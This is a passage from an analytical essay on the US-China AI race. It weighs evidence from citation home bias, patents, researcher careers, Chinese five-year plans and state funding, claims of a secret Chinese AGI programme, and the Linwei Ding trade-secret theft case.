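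For AI, a bigger weakness is that the tracker leaves out research that companies don't publish. OpenAI kept the method behind o1 secret, so one of the most important advances of 2024 added nothing to the American total. In the 2023 edition, Google was the top institution in natural language processing. If American companies publish less, the United States will fall in the ranking even if their research is improving. A drop in publishing may have helped China take the lead in natural language processing, but the tracker's figures cannot show whether it did.

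### Citing one's own country

Researchers everywhere tend to cite their compatriots, which makes citations a less reliable measure of a paper's quality. Qiu, Steinwender and Azoulay (2025), in *Paper tiger?*, measured this *home bias* for 3.75 million articles published in 461 leading journals between 2000 and 2021. They found that 57.2% of citations to Chinese articles came from China, while 37.1% of citations to American articles came from the United States.

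A country with many researchers will get many domestic citations even if nobody plays favourites. Qiu and colleagues therefore assumed that, without bias, a country's share of the citations to any article would match its share of the world's papers. They defined

home bias = domestic share of citations − share of the world's papers

For China this is 57.2% − 14.9% = 42.3%, the highest of any major country. For the United States it is 37.1% − 21.2% = 15.9%. To correct the ranking, they kept every foreign citation and cut the domestic ones down to the expected number, which amounts to

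corrected citations = total citations × (1 − home bias)

China's citation count falls from 16.9 million to about 9.8 million, and the country drops from second place to fourth, behind the United States, Britain and Germany. It also drops from 14th to 20th in citations per paper.

The result depends on how much one takes away. Here is an invented example:

| | Country A | Country B |
|---|---|---|
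| All citations | 100 | 80 |
| Domestic citations | 60 | 20 |
| Foreign citations | 40 | 60 |
| Share of the world's papers | 30% | 10% |
| Expected domestic citations | 30 | 8 |
| Corrected total | 70 | 68 |

With all citations included, country A leads country B by 100 to 80. Excluding domestic citations puts B ahead by 60 to 40, but it also penalizes A for having more researchers. Under a milder correction, A leads by 70 to 68.

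Deng, Ma and Liu (2026) came to nearly the opposite conclusion in *China's Shrinking Home Bias and Rising Disruptive Impact*. They took a network of about 45 million papers and repeatedly shuffled which paper cites which, keeping the publication years and each paper's number of references and citations the same. Then they compared the real share of domestic citations with the share in the shuffled networks. China's real share was still higher than chance would produce, but the excess had been falling for more than a decade and was comparatively low among the five major countries they studied.

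Much of the disagreement comes from arithmetic. Qiu and colleagues subtract the expected share of domestic citations from the actual share, while Deng and colleagues divide the actual share by the expected one. Suppose a country's domestic share rises from 30% to 57% while the expected share rises from 2% to 15%. The difference grows from 28 points to 42, but the ratio falls from 15 to less than 4. Dividing Qiu and colleagues' figures gives China 3.8 times the expected domestic citations, the United States 1.8 times and India more than seven times, so China no longer stands out. The ratio is the fairer guide to whether Chinese researchers behave unusually. Subtraction is better for correcting a ranking, because the number of extra citations distorts the ranking.

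Foreign citations are also biased. *Persistent geographical biases in global scientific collaboration and citations* (2026) found that Chinese researchers cite American work far more than the reverse, and that Americans show almost no tendency to cite Chinese work. If Americans are overlooking good Chinese papers, a ranking based on foreign citations will put China too low.

Qiu and colleagues' ranking is a poor guide to who is ahead now, because it adds up 22 years of citations, which favours the country that was strong at the start. They did not correct ASPI's tracker, but their percentages allow a rough check of it. Reducing China's 2019–2023 share of high-impact papers on machine learning by 42.3% and the American share by 15.9% would leave China ahead by about 21% to 13%. China's share would then be only 1.6 times the American one, which would make the monopoly risk low. The same reductions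 would turn the near-tie in natural language processing into a clear American lead. The true effect could be larger or smaller, because the tracker counts only whether a paper is in the top tenth, and losing some citations may not change that. A correction for home bias would therefore probably leave China's large leads in place, but it might erase the narrow ones.

Which country leads also depends on the citation cut-off. China can have more papers in the top tenth while the United States has more of the few that change the field. Qian and Liu quote figures showing that 50 of the 100 most-cited AI papers were American and 34 were Chinese.

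### Patents

Patent totals favour China even more. Qian and Liu report that China filed six times as many patent applications on generative AI (models that produce text, images and the like) as the United States over a decade. But an examiner may refuse an application, and ASPI points out that firms sometimes have reasons to patent things that aren't real innovations.

Stricter counts include only patents that an examiner has granted, that later patents cite, or that the owner has also filed abroad. Filing abroad is a useful sign of value because the owner has to pay for foreign lawyers, translators and fees. In a hypothetical case, Chinese applicants file 600 patent applications and Americans file 100. If examiners grant half of the Chinese applications and 70% of the American ones, China's 6-to-1 lead shrinks to about 4 to 1. If the Chinese applicants also file 5% of their applications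 abroad and the Americans file 40% of theirs, the United States leads 40 to 30 in foreign filings.

These percentages are invented, but to cancel a sixfold lead, a sceptic would have to show that American filings are six times as likely to pass the stricter test. None of the tests is perfect, because standards for granting patents differ between countries, home bias may affect patent citations as well, and a Chinese firm with a valuable invention may have no plans to sell it abroad.

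Counting patent applications can count the same invention several times, because an inventor who wants protection in five countries files five applications. Analysts therefore group the applications for one invention into a *patent family*. In a preliminary study of two technologies, ASPI gave full credit to every country named in a family, although it divides the credit for papers among countries. It acknowledged that this may overstate the role of countries that contributed little.

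Patent counts, like paper counts, miss frontier AI work that labs keep secret. A patent applicant has to disclose how the invention works, so a lab with a valuable training method may prefer not to apply.

### Where the researchers are

Counting researchers instead of papers puts the United States ahead of China. ASPI traced the careers of researchers who wrote highly cited papers between 2020 and 2024 in all 74 fields. The Strategist's *ASPI’s Critical Technology Tracker* (2025) reports that the United States employed the largest share of those who wrote the top 1% of papers and of those who wrote the top 10%. China and the European Union were close together in second place. China led 66 of the 74 fields by papers at the time.

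Both can be true, since one method counts authors and the other divides up credit for papers. The career data come from ORCID, a voluntary register of researchers, and leave out anyone whose entry is missing or lacks enough detail. If researchers in China are less likely to keep a full entry, the American share will look too large. Because the result covers every field from batteries to vaccines, it may not hold for AI alone.

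ASPI's data also show where China's researchers trained. In the 2023 edition, researchers with postgraduate training in the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia or New Zealand wrote a fifth of China's high-impact papers. In aircraft engines, about 69% of China's high-impact authors had trained in China, and about 22% had done postgraduate work in one of those five countries.

Such figures can't show that Chinese researchers are leaving the United States, though people sometimes cite them as evidence of it. Suppose 200 leading researchers in China trained in America. The share who stayed in America would be 80% if another 800 remained there, but 20% if only 50 did. To find out how many stay, someone has to start with a group of Chinese researchers in the United States and check where they work years later.

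Where researchers work also affects the paper counts. ASPI credits a paper to the address its author gives, so a Chinese scientist's papers count towards the American total while she works in California and towards China's after she moves to Beijing. American policy may affect whether such scientists move. Qiu and colleagues cite research suggesting that the China Initiative, which the US Justice Department began in 2018 to pursue theft of research and trade secrets, hurt American and Chinese scientists about equally.

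### From research to use

ASPI says the tracker measures research effort, not a country's current level of technology. A country can lead in highly cited papers but lag in products that millions of people use, because several steps separate the two.

The political scientist Jeffrey Ding thinks the later steps matter more. According to Klaassen and McDonald's *America is Running the Wrong AI Race* (2026), he argues in *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* that deploying a technology widely usually brings greater returns than chasing ever-smaller improvements in performance. On this view, a country would gain little from leading in papers if foreign firms were quicker to apply them.

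Klaassen and McDonald believe China may already be years ahead in deployment. They note that China uses more industrial robots than the rest of the world combined, and that it has 18 fully automated port terminals and is building 27 more. This is good evidence that China is skilled at automation, but many robots repeat fixed movements and need little AI.

Surveys of AI use are no more conclusive. Qian and Liu cite one in which 83% of Chinese firms and 65% of American ones regularly used generative AI, but more American firms than Chinese ones, 24% to 19%, used it throughout a process. Elsewhere they use a 2023 figure of 15% for Chinese firms. Klaassen and McDonald say that 40% of American and European firms have made AI part of their work. Some of this spread reflects different dates, but the surveys must also differ in how they define "use".

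One reply to Ding is that a country needs access to a technology before it can spread its use. Anthropic, for example, restricted who could use Mythos Preview. Even an open-weight model needs chips to serve millions of people, so America's advantage in compute helps with deployment as well as invention. Klaassen and McDonald also grant that a small edge in performance may be decisive in some military uses.

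A more fundamental reply is that earlier technologies, such as electricity, did not improve themselves. If AI's growing role in AI research does let the leader get further ahead, wide use of last year's model will be less of an advantage. Klaassen and McDonald wrote in January 2026, before the acceleration that Amodei reported that September, and the case for putting deployment first has since become harder to make. It still looks sound for a factory or a hospital, where a model close to the frontier can handle most tasks.

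## State plans and state money

Papers, chips and test scores are evidence of what a country has already done. To argue about what China will do next, people often cite its government's plans and budgets. They conclude that Beijing intends to win a race to powerful AI and that it is spending money to do so. These claims need separate evidence, because a government can badly want to win but spend little, or spend heavily on AI for reasons unrelated to a race.

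### What three Chinese plans contain

In May 2017 AlphaGo, a Google program, beat China's top player of the board game Go. Chinese commentators called it China's "Sputnik moment", and two months later the State Council published the plan that first alarmed Washington. The US-China Economic and Security Review Commission (USCC), which advises Congress, recounts this in *U.S.-China Competition in Emerging Technologies* (2024). The State Council wanted China to be the world's main centre of AI innovation by 2030, with an AI industry worth 1 trillion yuan.

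That target was less ambitious than it sounds. *China Hawks are Manufacturing an AI Arms Race*, a November 2024 article in the newsletter Obsolete, compares it with a market forecast of 2030 AI sales of $155 billion for China and $224 billion for the United States. A trillion yuan was worth about $138 billion at the 2024 exchange rate, or about $190 billion by the article's own conversion. Either way, China could have hit its target and still had the smaller industry. This looks like a plan for ordinary industrial growth, but it is weaker evidence about what Chinese leaders want now, since few governments were thinking about AGI in 2017.

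Premier Li Qiang announced the AI+ initiative in 2024, and detailed guidance followed in the summer of 2025. The initiative is meant to spread the use of AI across science, industry, public services and government. Transformer found no reference in it to AGI or superintelligence. The most urgent aims were to boost the economy and cope with demographic problems.

China's latest five-year plan, which runs to 2030, came out in March 2026. In DigiChina's *Technology in China’s 15th Five-Year Plan* (2026), a collection of comments by specialists, Martin Chorzempa of the Peterson Institute counts 52 mentions of AI, up from six in the 2021 plan. The 140-page plan mentions general AI in only part of one sentence, which the forum post *China declares AGI development to be a part of 5-year plan* quotes as "explore development paths for general artificial intelligence".

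In EUCLERA's *Outline of the 15th Five-Year Plan (2026-2030)*, an English translation, the Chinese government promises "unconventional measures to drive decisive breakthroughs" in chips, machine tools, basic software and a few other fields. MIT FutureTech's *China intensifies push to become world leader in tech and AI* (2026) presents a similar phrase, "extraordinary measures", as a pledge to lead the world in AI and quantum technology. But the translated passage does not list AI. AI appears in the next section, where the government promises only to strengthen its "strategic technology deployment". A crash programme for chips would still help Chinese AI a great deal, because chips are what it lacks most.

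The plan also lists a "brain-inspired general intelligence system" as a goal under brain science, where it is easy to miss after new treatments for brain diseases. This may be a modest research project, and one line gives little detail about it. But people who say that general AI gets only half a sentence in the plan have overlooked it.

Transformer notes that the Chinese term for AGI translates more directly as "general-purpose artificial intelligence", which suggests a versatile tool more than a machine that surpasses humans. Trivium China's *15th Five-Year Plan puts AI at center of digital economy agenda* (2026) calls the plan the first consequential national policy document to mention AGI. Others trace the same Chinese phrase back to 2017, so whether the plan was the first depends on the translation.

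### Wide use or general AI

Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment and Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution think China mainly aims to get AI widely used. Sheehan told Transformer that the Communist Party has long asked what AI can do for its economic, political and social goals over the next five years. Chan says Chinese developers are competing on "efficiency, adoption, and physical integration" while American companies spend hundreds of billions of dollars on data centres to create artificial general intelligence. China's main economic planning agency has compared AI to the steam engine, electricity and the internet. The Wire China's *China isn’t racing to artificial general intelligence — but U.S. companies are* (2025) takes the same view as Sheehan and Chan.

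The best evidence for this reading is that Beijing does not appear to be concentrating chips. A state would have to gather an enormous number of them in a few hands to build AGI the way American labs are trying to, and Transformer reports no concerted move to do so. The five-year plan does include a national computing network, but its purpose is to send work to data centres with spare capacity. A published plan can't rule out a secret programme, and China built its atomic bomb in secret. But a secret AGI programme would also need scarce chips, and the labs that went without them would probably notice.

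But the plan also uses the language of a contest. Chorzempa quotes phrases about winning the "strategic initiative" in "fierce international competition" and finds the approach strikingly similar to the American AI Action Plan. In the translation, though, those phrases come from an opening chapter about the entire economy, so they reveal little about AI in particular. More concretely, Paul Triolo of the Asia Society notes that the government will explore building "ultra-large" computing clusters. Frontier labs need such clusters for training, but they are also useful for serving millions of customers. The German Marshall Fund's *China's Next Technology Push* emphasises wide use, but even it claims only that Beijing is not focusing "exclusively" on the frontier.

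Chinese company heads are blunter, and the chief executives of DeepSeek, Zhipu AI and Alibaba have all talked of pursuing AGI. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, 2025) cites a Bloomberg report that Alibaba's chief executive had made AGI the company's primary objective, and lists Alibaba among the companies explicitly aiming for superintelligence. Transformer objects that the spending doesn't match the words, since Zhipu has raised about $2 billion while Microsoft alone has put $13 billion into OpenAI. That is a fair point about Zhipu, a start-up, but it has little bearing on Alibaba, which can pay for research out of its shopping and cloud businesses.

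Low spending is ambiguous evidence because Chinese labs can't freely buy the best chips. Chan himself attributes their priorities partly to "industry constraints". Kwan Yee Ng of Concordia AI, a safety consultancy in Beijing, says that labs with fewer chips and less capital would be foolish to bet everything on scale. If that is right, the emphasis on wide use is partly a response to scarcity and could change if chips became plentiful. Some Chinese scientists also mean something different by AGI. Andrew Yao, the country's only winner of the Turing Award, computing's highest prize, argues that true AGI must have a body and act in the physical world.

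Chinese companies could build artificial general intelligence (AGI) without a state plan for it, just as American companies began pursuing it without one. Ben Murphy of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology writes in the DigiChina collection that the 2026 plan gives leading companies more freedom to choose their technical routes, even on state-funded projects. There is good evidence that some Chinese companies want AGI and that their government helps them in many ways, but no good public evidence that Beijing is directing a national race to build it.

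### The alleged crash programme of 2017

In 2026 the New Yorker reported that Sam Altman of OpenAI had told US intelligence officials in 2017 that China had launched an "AGI Manhattan Project" and that OpenAI needed billions of dollars in government money to keep up. When the officials asked for his source, he answered, "I've heard things," according to Landymore's *OpenAI Staffers Horrified When Senior Leadership Hatched "Insane" Plan*.

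Kanchwala (2026), in *Sam Altman Accused Of Attempting To Secure Billions From US Government*, adds that Altman repeated the claim at several meetings and promised proof but never provided it. Officials investigated and found no evidence of such a programme. One concluded that "it was just being used as a sales pitch".

These accounts all retell the New Yorker's reporting, so they count as one source, and none includes Altman's side. Landymore writes that the official thought Altman had "made it all up", which goes further than the official's own words. A person can use a rumour as a sales pitch and still believe it. China did publish its AI plan that July, so the rumour may have had some basis. But if the rumour came from that plan, a published industrial plan was being described as a secret crash programme by the time officials heard about it from someone who wanted money.

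The story was at least specific enough to check. A programme on the scale of the Manhattan Project would have had staff, sites and a budget, which American intelligence agencies are good at finding.

### The commission's call for an American version

In November 2024 the USCC's top recommendation to Congress was a "Manhattan Project-like program" to acquire AGI. The government would sign multiyear contracts with AI, cloud and data-centre companies and give the project a "DX rating", the Pentagon's highest priority, which puts a buyer at the front of the queue for scarce supplies. Jacob Helberg, a commissioner, told Reuters that "China is racing towards AGI".

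Obsolete searched the commission's 793-page report for evidence of this and found none. The report mentioned AGI only a handful of times, always in passages recommending that the United States build it. Its technology chapter discussed Chinese ambitions and subsidies at length, but the commission found that the United States led in advanced chips, total compute, cloud services and AI models. It cited Alibaba's chairman, who had said in April of that year that Chinese firms were at least two years behind.

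The Obsolete article also lists technical slips, such as references to a nonexistent product called "ChatGPT-3". These are embarrassing but irrelevant to whether China was racing. The commission's definition of AGI is a bigger problem because it sets two different standards in one sentence. Systems must be "as good as or better than" humans in every cognitive domain, and they must also surpass the sharpest human minds at every task. A system could meet the first standard years before the second, so Congress would not know when the race had been won.

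Commissioner Michael Kuiken explained the reasoning to Axios (2025), saying he had told the other commissioners to assume that China could surprise them at any time, and not to wait for the intelligence agencies to discover that it was further ahead than they thought. This argument for taking precautions has some merit, since American intelligence got the date of the Soviet atomic bomb wrong by years. But it applies whatever China is doing, so no finding could count against it, and anyone who accepts it can skip the check that officials made in 2017. It also ignores the harm the precautions could do, which would be great if an American programme provoked a Chinese one.

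Randall Schriver, the commission's vice chair, told Axios that DeepSeek's advances had come at a helpful time. But they came two months after the recommendation, so they could not have been a reason for it. They also showed what one Chinese company could do, which does not prove that the state had a programme.

The commission published its evidence, and in that important respect it behaved better than Altman reportedly did. Anyone could see that the evidence showed China was ambitious and the United States was ahead, but that the commission had assumed the two were in a race.

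### Counting state money

Transformer reports that Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI, told a House subcommittee that China was spending three times as much as the United States on AI. Testing such a claim requires knowing whose spending it covers, in which year, and what counts as AI. Even then, Chinese spending is hard to add up. The state supports technology through grants, tax breaks, cheap loans, state-owned companies and investment funds, and an analyst can easily count some of this money twice and overlook other parts.

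*Government guidance funds* combine state money with private capital and invest it in industries that Beijing favours. The size officials announce for a fund is a target, and they still have to raise the money. The USCC cites research by Ngor Luong, Zachary Arnold and Ben Murphy, who found that most guidance funds fall short of their objectives, for reasons that include unrealistic goals, bureaucracy and poor management.

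Funds also invest in each other. Suppose a national fund announces 10 billion yuan and collects 8 billion, all from the state. It puts 3 billion of this into a city fund, which announces a size of 6 billion but receives only 1 billion from the city. The city fund then invests its 4 billion in a chipmaker. An analyst could get four different totals from these events:

| What the analyst adds up | Total, billion yuan |
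|---|---|
| Both announced sizes and the investment in the chipmaker | 20 |
| Both announced sizes | 16 |
| New state money paid into the funds | 9 |
| Money that has reached a company | 4 |

Totals for Chinese state investment in chips may count some money twice. The Economist Intelligence Unit estimated that the state had led more than $150 billion of investment in the industry since 2014. In May 2024 China's main chip fund announced $47.5 billion in funding. The USCC added the two figures to get $197.5 billion, but said the total was right only if this was "all new money".

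Loans can inflate a total even more. Triolo puts Chinese bank loans to small and medium-sized technology firms at 3.63 trillion yuan, or about $500 billion, at the end of 2025. The firms must repay the loans, so the subsidy is only the discount on the interest. If, hypothetically, they paid two percentage points less than the market rate, the discount would be worth about $10 billion a year, spread across every kind of technology.

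Other counts miss state money. By June 2024 the Chinese government had put about $6.2 billion into a project to build data centres in the west of the country, and other investors had put in more than $28.4 billion. Direct government money was therefore about 18% of the total. But three state-owned telephone companies were investing a combined $14.3 billion in the project, and if the $28.4 billion includes that money, the state's share was about 59%.

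Official figures are also a poor guide to the Chinese state's role in research spending as a whole. In OECD figures, governments pay for roughly a fifth of research and development in both China and the United States. The research firm Rhodium Group estimated in 2023 that about 60% of all financing for Chinese science and technology came from government-related sources, including tax incentives and money outside the official budget. The two estimates cover different things, and a fair comparison between the countries would also count American tax breaks.

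Purchasing power complicates any comparison in dollars, because a dollar buys more of an engineer's time in China than in California. In 2021, American high-tech multinationals spent $529 billion on research and development, 3.4 times the $154 billion their Chinese counterparts spent. After an adjustment for wages, the Americans spent only 1.8 times as much.

This purchasing-power adjustment suits salaries but not chips, which cost a Chinese lab at least as much as an American one. Suppose a Chinese lab spends $50 million on staff and $50 million on Nvidia chips. Its budget is worth about $145 million in American terms (50 × 1.9 + 50). Applying the adjustment to the whole budget would give $190 million, an overstatement that grows with the lab's spending on compute.

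### $285.9 billion against $12.4 billion

Comparisons of private investment make China look far behind. Caixin Global's *U.S. and China Reach Near-Parity in AI Model Performance, Report Finds* (2026) cites Stanford HAI's figure of $285.9 billion for private investment in American AI in 2025. That was 23 times the Chinese figure, which would be about $12.4 billion.

The comparison leaves out state-backed capital, which matters much more in China. Stanford HAI estimated that Chinese government funds invested $184 billion in AI from 2000 to 2023. That averages less than $8 billion a year, but the funds probably invested most of it recently. Spread over ten years, it would be about $18 billion a year, and adding the $12.4 billion of private money would give China about $31 billion. Rhodium's estimate gives a similar answer. If private money were only 40% of the financing for Chinese AI, as it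 was for technology in general, the total would also be $31 billion. Both calculations are crude, and their close agreement is partly luck.

On either calculation, the American lead shrinks from 23-to-1 to about 9-to-1. Even adding the funds' entire $184 billion to a single year of Chinese private investment would bring the total to $196 billion, still well short of the American figure. The comparison would also have to include American government spending.

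| Comparison | United States | China | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| All research and development, 2021, at purchasing power | $806 billion | $668 billion | 1.2 |
| Research by high-tech multinationals, 2021, after adjusting for wages | | | 1.8 |
| The same, without adjusting | $529 billion | $154 billion | 3.4 |
| AI investment, 2025, with a rough allowance for Chinese state funds | $286 billion | $31 billion | 9 |
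| Private AI investment, 2025 | $286 billion | $12 billion | 23 |

The investment figures also leave out most of what large companies spend from their own revenue. Google and Alibaba can build data centres without new investors, and that spending would not appear in either country's total. An American speaker can choose figures from the top of the table to argue for more public funding, or from the bottom to reassure shareholders. None of these rows supports Wang's claim that China spends three times as much, although his claim covers different years and kinds of spending.

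Spending also doesn't translate reliably into results. Chinese models trail American ones by months even though the US invests far more, which suggests either that Chinese labs use their money well or that a lot of American money goes on things that don't improve the best model, such as serving customers. China also wastes a lot of resources. Baidu's chief executive, Robin Li, complained in 2024 that the country had "too many" large language models, which squandered computing power. Kendra Schaefer of the consultancy Trivium China writes in the DigiChina collection that local governments rushed to build data centres to meet official targets, often without regard for demand.

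The Chinese state's record is better in some industries than others. In its 2015 plan, Made in China 2025, Beijing set market-share targets for ten industries, including 80% of the home market for electric cars and batteries. The South China Morning Post judged in 2024 that China had met or exceeded 86% of the plan's targets. Yet after a decade of state investment in chips, Chinese firms were still about five years behind in mass-producing the most advanced processors. A funded state plan is therefore a reason to take Chinese ambitions seriously, but results have depended heavily on how hard the technology is and whether China can buy the tools to make it.

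### How a false race claim can come true

If Americans act on a false claim that China is racing to AGI, Chinese officials may decide to start racing. Political scientists call this a *security dilemma*, in which one state's efforts to protect itself make another feel less safe, and the other responds in kind. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, an AI researcher whose work Transformer draws on, calls the race for decisive advantage a "dangerous fiction" because it could become self-fulfilling.

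Slashdot's *Eric Schmidt Argues Against a 'Manhattan Project for AGI'* summarises a paper by Schmidt, Wang and Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety. They warned that an American crash programme to gain exclusive control of superintelligence could provoke fierce Chinese retaliation, perhaps a cyberattack. They objected that such a plan assumes rivals would accept permanent inferiority. Schmidt and Wang had both spent years urging Washington to compete harder with China, so they are unlikely to have underrated the rivalry.

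A claim may also change the debate inside the rival country. Samm Sacks was at an AI conference in Shanghai in July 2025 when the White House published its Action Plan. At one meeting, a Chinese participant complained that the plan's opening line, about a race for global dominance, made things very hard for people in China who wanted safety rules. This is a single remark, but the effect is plausible because American officials face the same pressure when they propose rules.

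OpenAI staff reportedly discussed deliberately starting a funding race between governments. Landymore writes that in 2017 co-founder Greg Brockman mused about playing governments off against each other, for instance in a bidding war for OpenAI's technology. Jack Clark, then the company's policy director, described the idea as a "prisoner's dilemma, where all of the nations need to give us funding", because each government that paid would have made it more dangerous for the others not to. OpenAI dropped the plan after some employees threatened to quit.

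Some evidence suggests that China responds to American policy. Triolo finds that the 2026 five-year plan puts much more emphasis on security than its predecessor, which officials drafted before the sweeping American chip controls. The USCC says the controls led China's chip industry to develop faster and spend more. But China had wanted its own chips long before 2022, and it mainly sped up its existing push for self-sufficiency. The half-sentence in the plan is very little evidence that the controls also pushed Beijing towards a race to AGI.

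The earlier Chinese plans seem to have been responses to American technology more than to American rhetoric. The 2017 plan followed AlphaGo, and the AI+ initiative came after ChatGPT surprised the Chinese AI industry. If Beijing reacts mainly to what American labs build, toning down the claims made in Washington won't do much to prevent a race.

The pseudonymous writer Gwern, in a comment that Obsolete reprints, argues that winning could also start the race. An American AGI would show China that AGI was possible and give it an urgent reason to catch up, and the United States would have perhaps a year to respond. Gwern compares this to the original Manhattan Project, which began as a race against Germany and continued after it was clear that Germany had no serious project. Once the Americans had the bomb, other countries were bound to want one. The comparison is imperfect, because Soviet spies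 were stealing the design before the bomb was built, but Gwern is right to ask what the United States would do with that year.

Claims that there is no race can also affect the outcome. Schriver told Axios that the greater worry was an America "complacent and asleep at the switch" while China surged ahead. A government that believed China had no interest in AGI might guard its labs so poorly that China could easily catch up.

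If Beijing launched a crash programme in 2027, that would not make the 2017 story true or supply the evidence missing from the commission's report. It also would not prove that American talk caused the programme, since what American labs had built by then might have been enough to prompt it.

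## Espionage and copying

A country that can't match American spending might still catch up by taking what American labs have built. People who make this claim usually cite a theft. To show that the theft affected the race, they need separate evidence for each of three things: that the thief got something valuable, that the rival could use it, and that using it changed the rival's position.

All three steps hold for the Soviet atomic bomb. Spies passed on the American design, Soviet engineers built a close copy, and their test in 1949 ended the American monopoly. But the third step is hard to measure even in this clear case. Historians still argue about how much time the copying saved, because the Soviet Union had excellent physicists who would probably have built a bomb eventually without it.

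### Fourteen thousand pages from Google

The best-documented theft in AI began in May 2022, when Linwei Ding, a Chinese software engineer who had joined Google in 2019, started copying internal documents. He pasted their text into the notes app on his work laptop, turned the notes into PDFs and uploaded them to his own cloud account. By the following spring he had copied 1,255 documents, or about 14,000 pages, according to Courthouse News' *Judge skeptical of economic espionage charges in ex-Google engineer’s AI secrets case*. The trial concerned 105 of them, which described Google's AI chips, the network cards that connect them, and the software that makes thousands of chips work as one supercomputer.

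In June 2022 Ding was also discussing a job as chief technology officer of a start-up in China, and by early 2023 he was setting up his own company, Shanghai Zhisuan Technology. According to the Justice Department's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage*, he promised potential investors an AI supercomputer based on a modified copy of Google's. He downloaded the files to his own computer in December 2023 and resigned from Google less than two weeks later.

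Prosecutors first charged Ding with four counts of stealing trade secrets (Tucker, 2024, *Former Google engineer charged with stealing AI trade secrets for Chinese firms*). A year later they replaced these with seven counts of theft and seven of economic espionage, a more serious crime that requires the thief to intend or know that a foreign government will benefit. A jury convicted him on all 14 counts in January 2026. An FBI official said Ding had stolen the secrets "on behalf of China's government", and the Washington think tank FDD repeated this in *Justice Department Marks First Successful Prosecution of Chinese AI-Related Economic Espionage* (2026).

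In August the judge, Vince Chhabria, threw out the espionage convictions and let the theft convictions stand, as Reuters' *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* (2026) reported. One problem was that the prosecutors had based their case on uploads that ended in April 2023, but their evidence about the Chinese government came from that autumn, when Ding applied to a state-sponsored "talent plan" in Shanghai. His aims in the autumn are weak evidence of what he intended in April. Even for the later months, the judge found only "an intent to make money off the Chinese government", as quoted in MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding acquitted of economic espionage by US judge* (2026).

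Prosecutors didn't have to prove that Ding was working for China, although The Next Web's *Ex-Google engineer’s espionage convictions overturned, theft convictions stand* gives their failure to do so as the reason for the ruling. Under the Second Circuit's *United States of America v. Xiaoqing Zheng* (2024), an appeals court ruling about another engineer, a thief can commit economic espionage without a foreign government's involvement if he intended the theft to benefit one or knew that it would. The prosecutors failed to meet this lower standard, though the Justice Department is appealing.

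The theft convictions stand, so the first step of the test is met. On the second, a prosecutor told the jury that the files would let Ding "skip huge parts of the design process" of a machine that had taken Google more than ten years to develop. She also said he uploaded more documents when investors asked for technical details. Ding's lawyer replied that he "never used them, he never transferred them, he never tried to sell them", according to Bloomberg Government's *Google AI Espionage Trial Ends With Focus on Engineer’s Intent* (2026). MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding loses bid for acquittal, new US trial* (2026) reported that in June the judge found "overwhelming evidence" that Ding had meant to benefit himself and Zhisuan. So he planned to use the files, but the prosecutors named no chip or computer that Zhisuan had built with them.

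There was no finished product, so there is no evidence for the third step. Even with a complete design, Zhisuan would have needed a factory to make the chips, and American controls keep Chinese designers from using the best factories. The judge called the theft "ad hoc, disorganized and feeble", according to Law360's *Ex-Google Engineer Wins Partial Acquittal After IP Theft Trial*, and sentenced Ding to a day less than a year in prison. Ding must also pay about $190,000 in restitution, as Miller (2026) reported in *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets*.

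The case is much better evidence about American security than about Chinese gains. A disorganised thief spent about a year copying confidential files at Google, one of the world's richest technology companies. His lawyers argued that the documents weren't really secret, because more than 160,000 employees could open many of them. The jury rejected that defence, but if that many employees did have access, a more careful thief could have taken the same files. This supports a warning about what might happen, which is a weaker claim than that China has already gained.

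In October 2026 the State Department imposed sanctions on Zhisuan, on the start-up programme MiraclePlus, which had given Zhisuan seed money, and on three entities linked to MiraclePlus. According to ABC News' *Beijing blasts US sanctions on 5 Chinese firms tied to ex-Google engineer* (2026), the department said that Zhisuan had "knowingly engaged in, or benefitted from" significant theft. The sanctions add little to the evidence, because the department did not have to persuade a jury. China's commerce ministry replied that the country's AI achievements had nothing to do with stolen secrets. Ding's conviction does not refute that, since nobody has traced any Chinese achievement to his files, but one case can't prove such a broad denial either.

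### $225 billion to $600 billion a year

Speakers who want a total often say that theft of intellectual property costs the United States between $225 billion and $600 billion a year. The figure comes from the IP Commission (2017), a private group led by a former director of national intelligence, Dennis Blair, and a former ambassador to China, Jon Huntsman. It adds three estimates, all based on data from around 2015:

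| | Low, $ billion | High, $ billion | How the commission got it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counterfeit goods | 29 | 41 | A fifth of estimated sales of fakes |
| Pirated software | 18 | 18 | 0.1% of American GDP |
| Stolen trade secrets | 180 | 540 | 1% to 3% of American GDP |
| Total | 227 | 599 | |

Trade secrets make up 79% of the low total and 90% of the high one, so the figure depends almost entirely on the assumption that thieves take 1% to 3% of GDP. The commission took that range from a 2014 report by the accounting firm PricewaterhouseCoopers and CREATe, an organisation that promotes intellectual property protection. Pamela Passman, who ran CREATe, told a Senate committee that year that few companies know or admit what they have lost, so the researchers based their estimate on other hidden activities, or "proxies", including fraud, corruption and black markets (Passman, 2014).

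The economists Dan Ciuriak and Maria Ptashkina examined the method in *Quantifying Trade Secret Theft* (2021). The 2014 report had listed eight proxies and supported its range with the four that fell between 1% and 3% of GDP. Ciuriak and Ptashkina call the choice arbitrary and say these activities have nothing in common with the theft of secrets except that they are illegal. That seems right, since the amount of tax people evade doesn't indicate how many chip designs they steal.

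An estimate based on a fixed percentage of GDP also rises as the economy grows, even if theft does not. Applied to an economy of $30 trillion, the same assumption would give $300 billion to $900 billion of stolen secrets a year.

The high estimate, $540 billion of stolen secrets, is hard to reconcile with American spending on research and development. That spending came to about 2.5% of GDP that year, or $450 billion in an $18 trillion economy, which is less than the estimated value of the thefts. The estimate isn't impossible, because a secret may be worth more than it cost to develop and thieves can take old ones, but it would mean theft on an extraordinary scale.

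American courts award about $100 million a year in damages for trade secret theft, or 0.056% of the commission's low estimate. Ciuriak and Ptashkina doubt that firms would let nearly all theft go unpunished. But companies can't sue over thefts they never notice, and winning a lawsuit against a thief abroad may be worth little, which weakens their argument.

Ciuriak and Ptashkina prefer to compare stolen secrets with shoplifting. American retailers lose about 1.62% of their stock to theft and fraud. Foreigners legally paid American firms $128.75 billion for the use of intellectual property in 2019. If thieves abroad took a similar fraction, the loss would be

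$128.75 billion × 1.62% ≈ $2.1 billion a year

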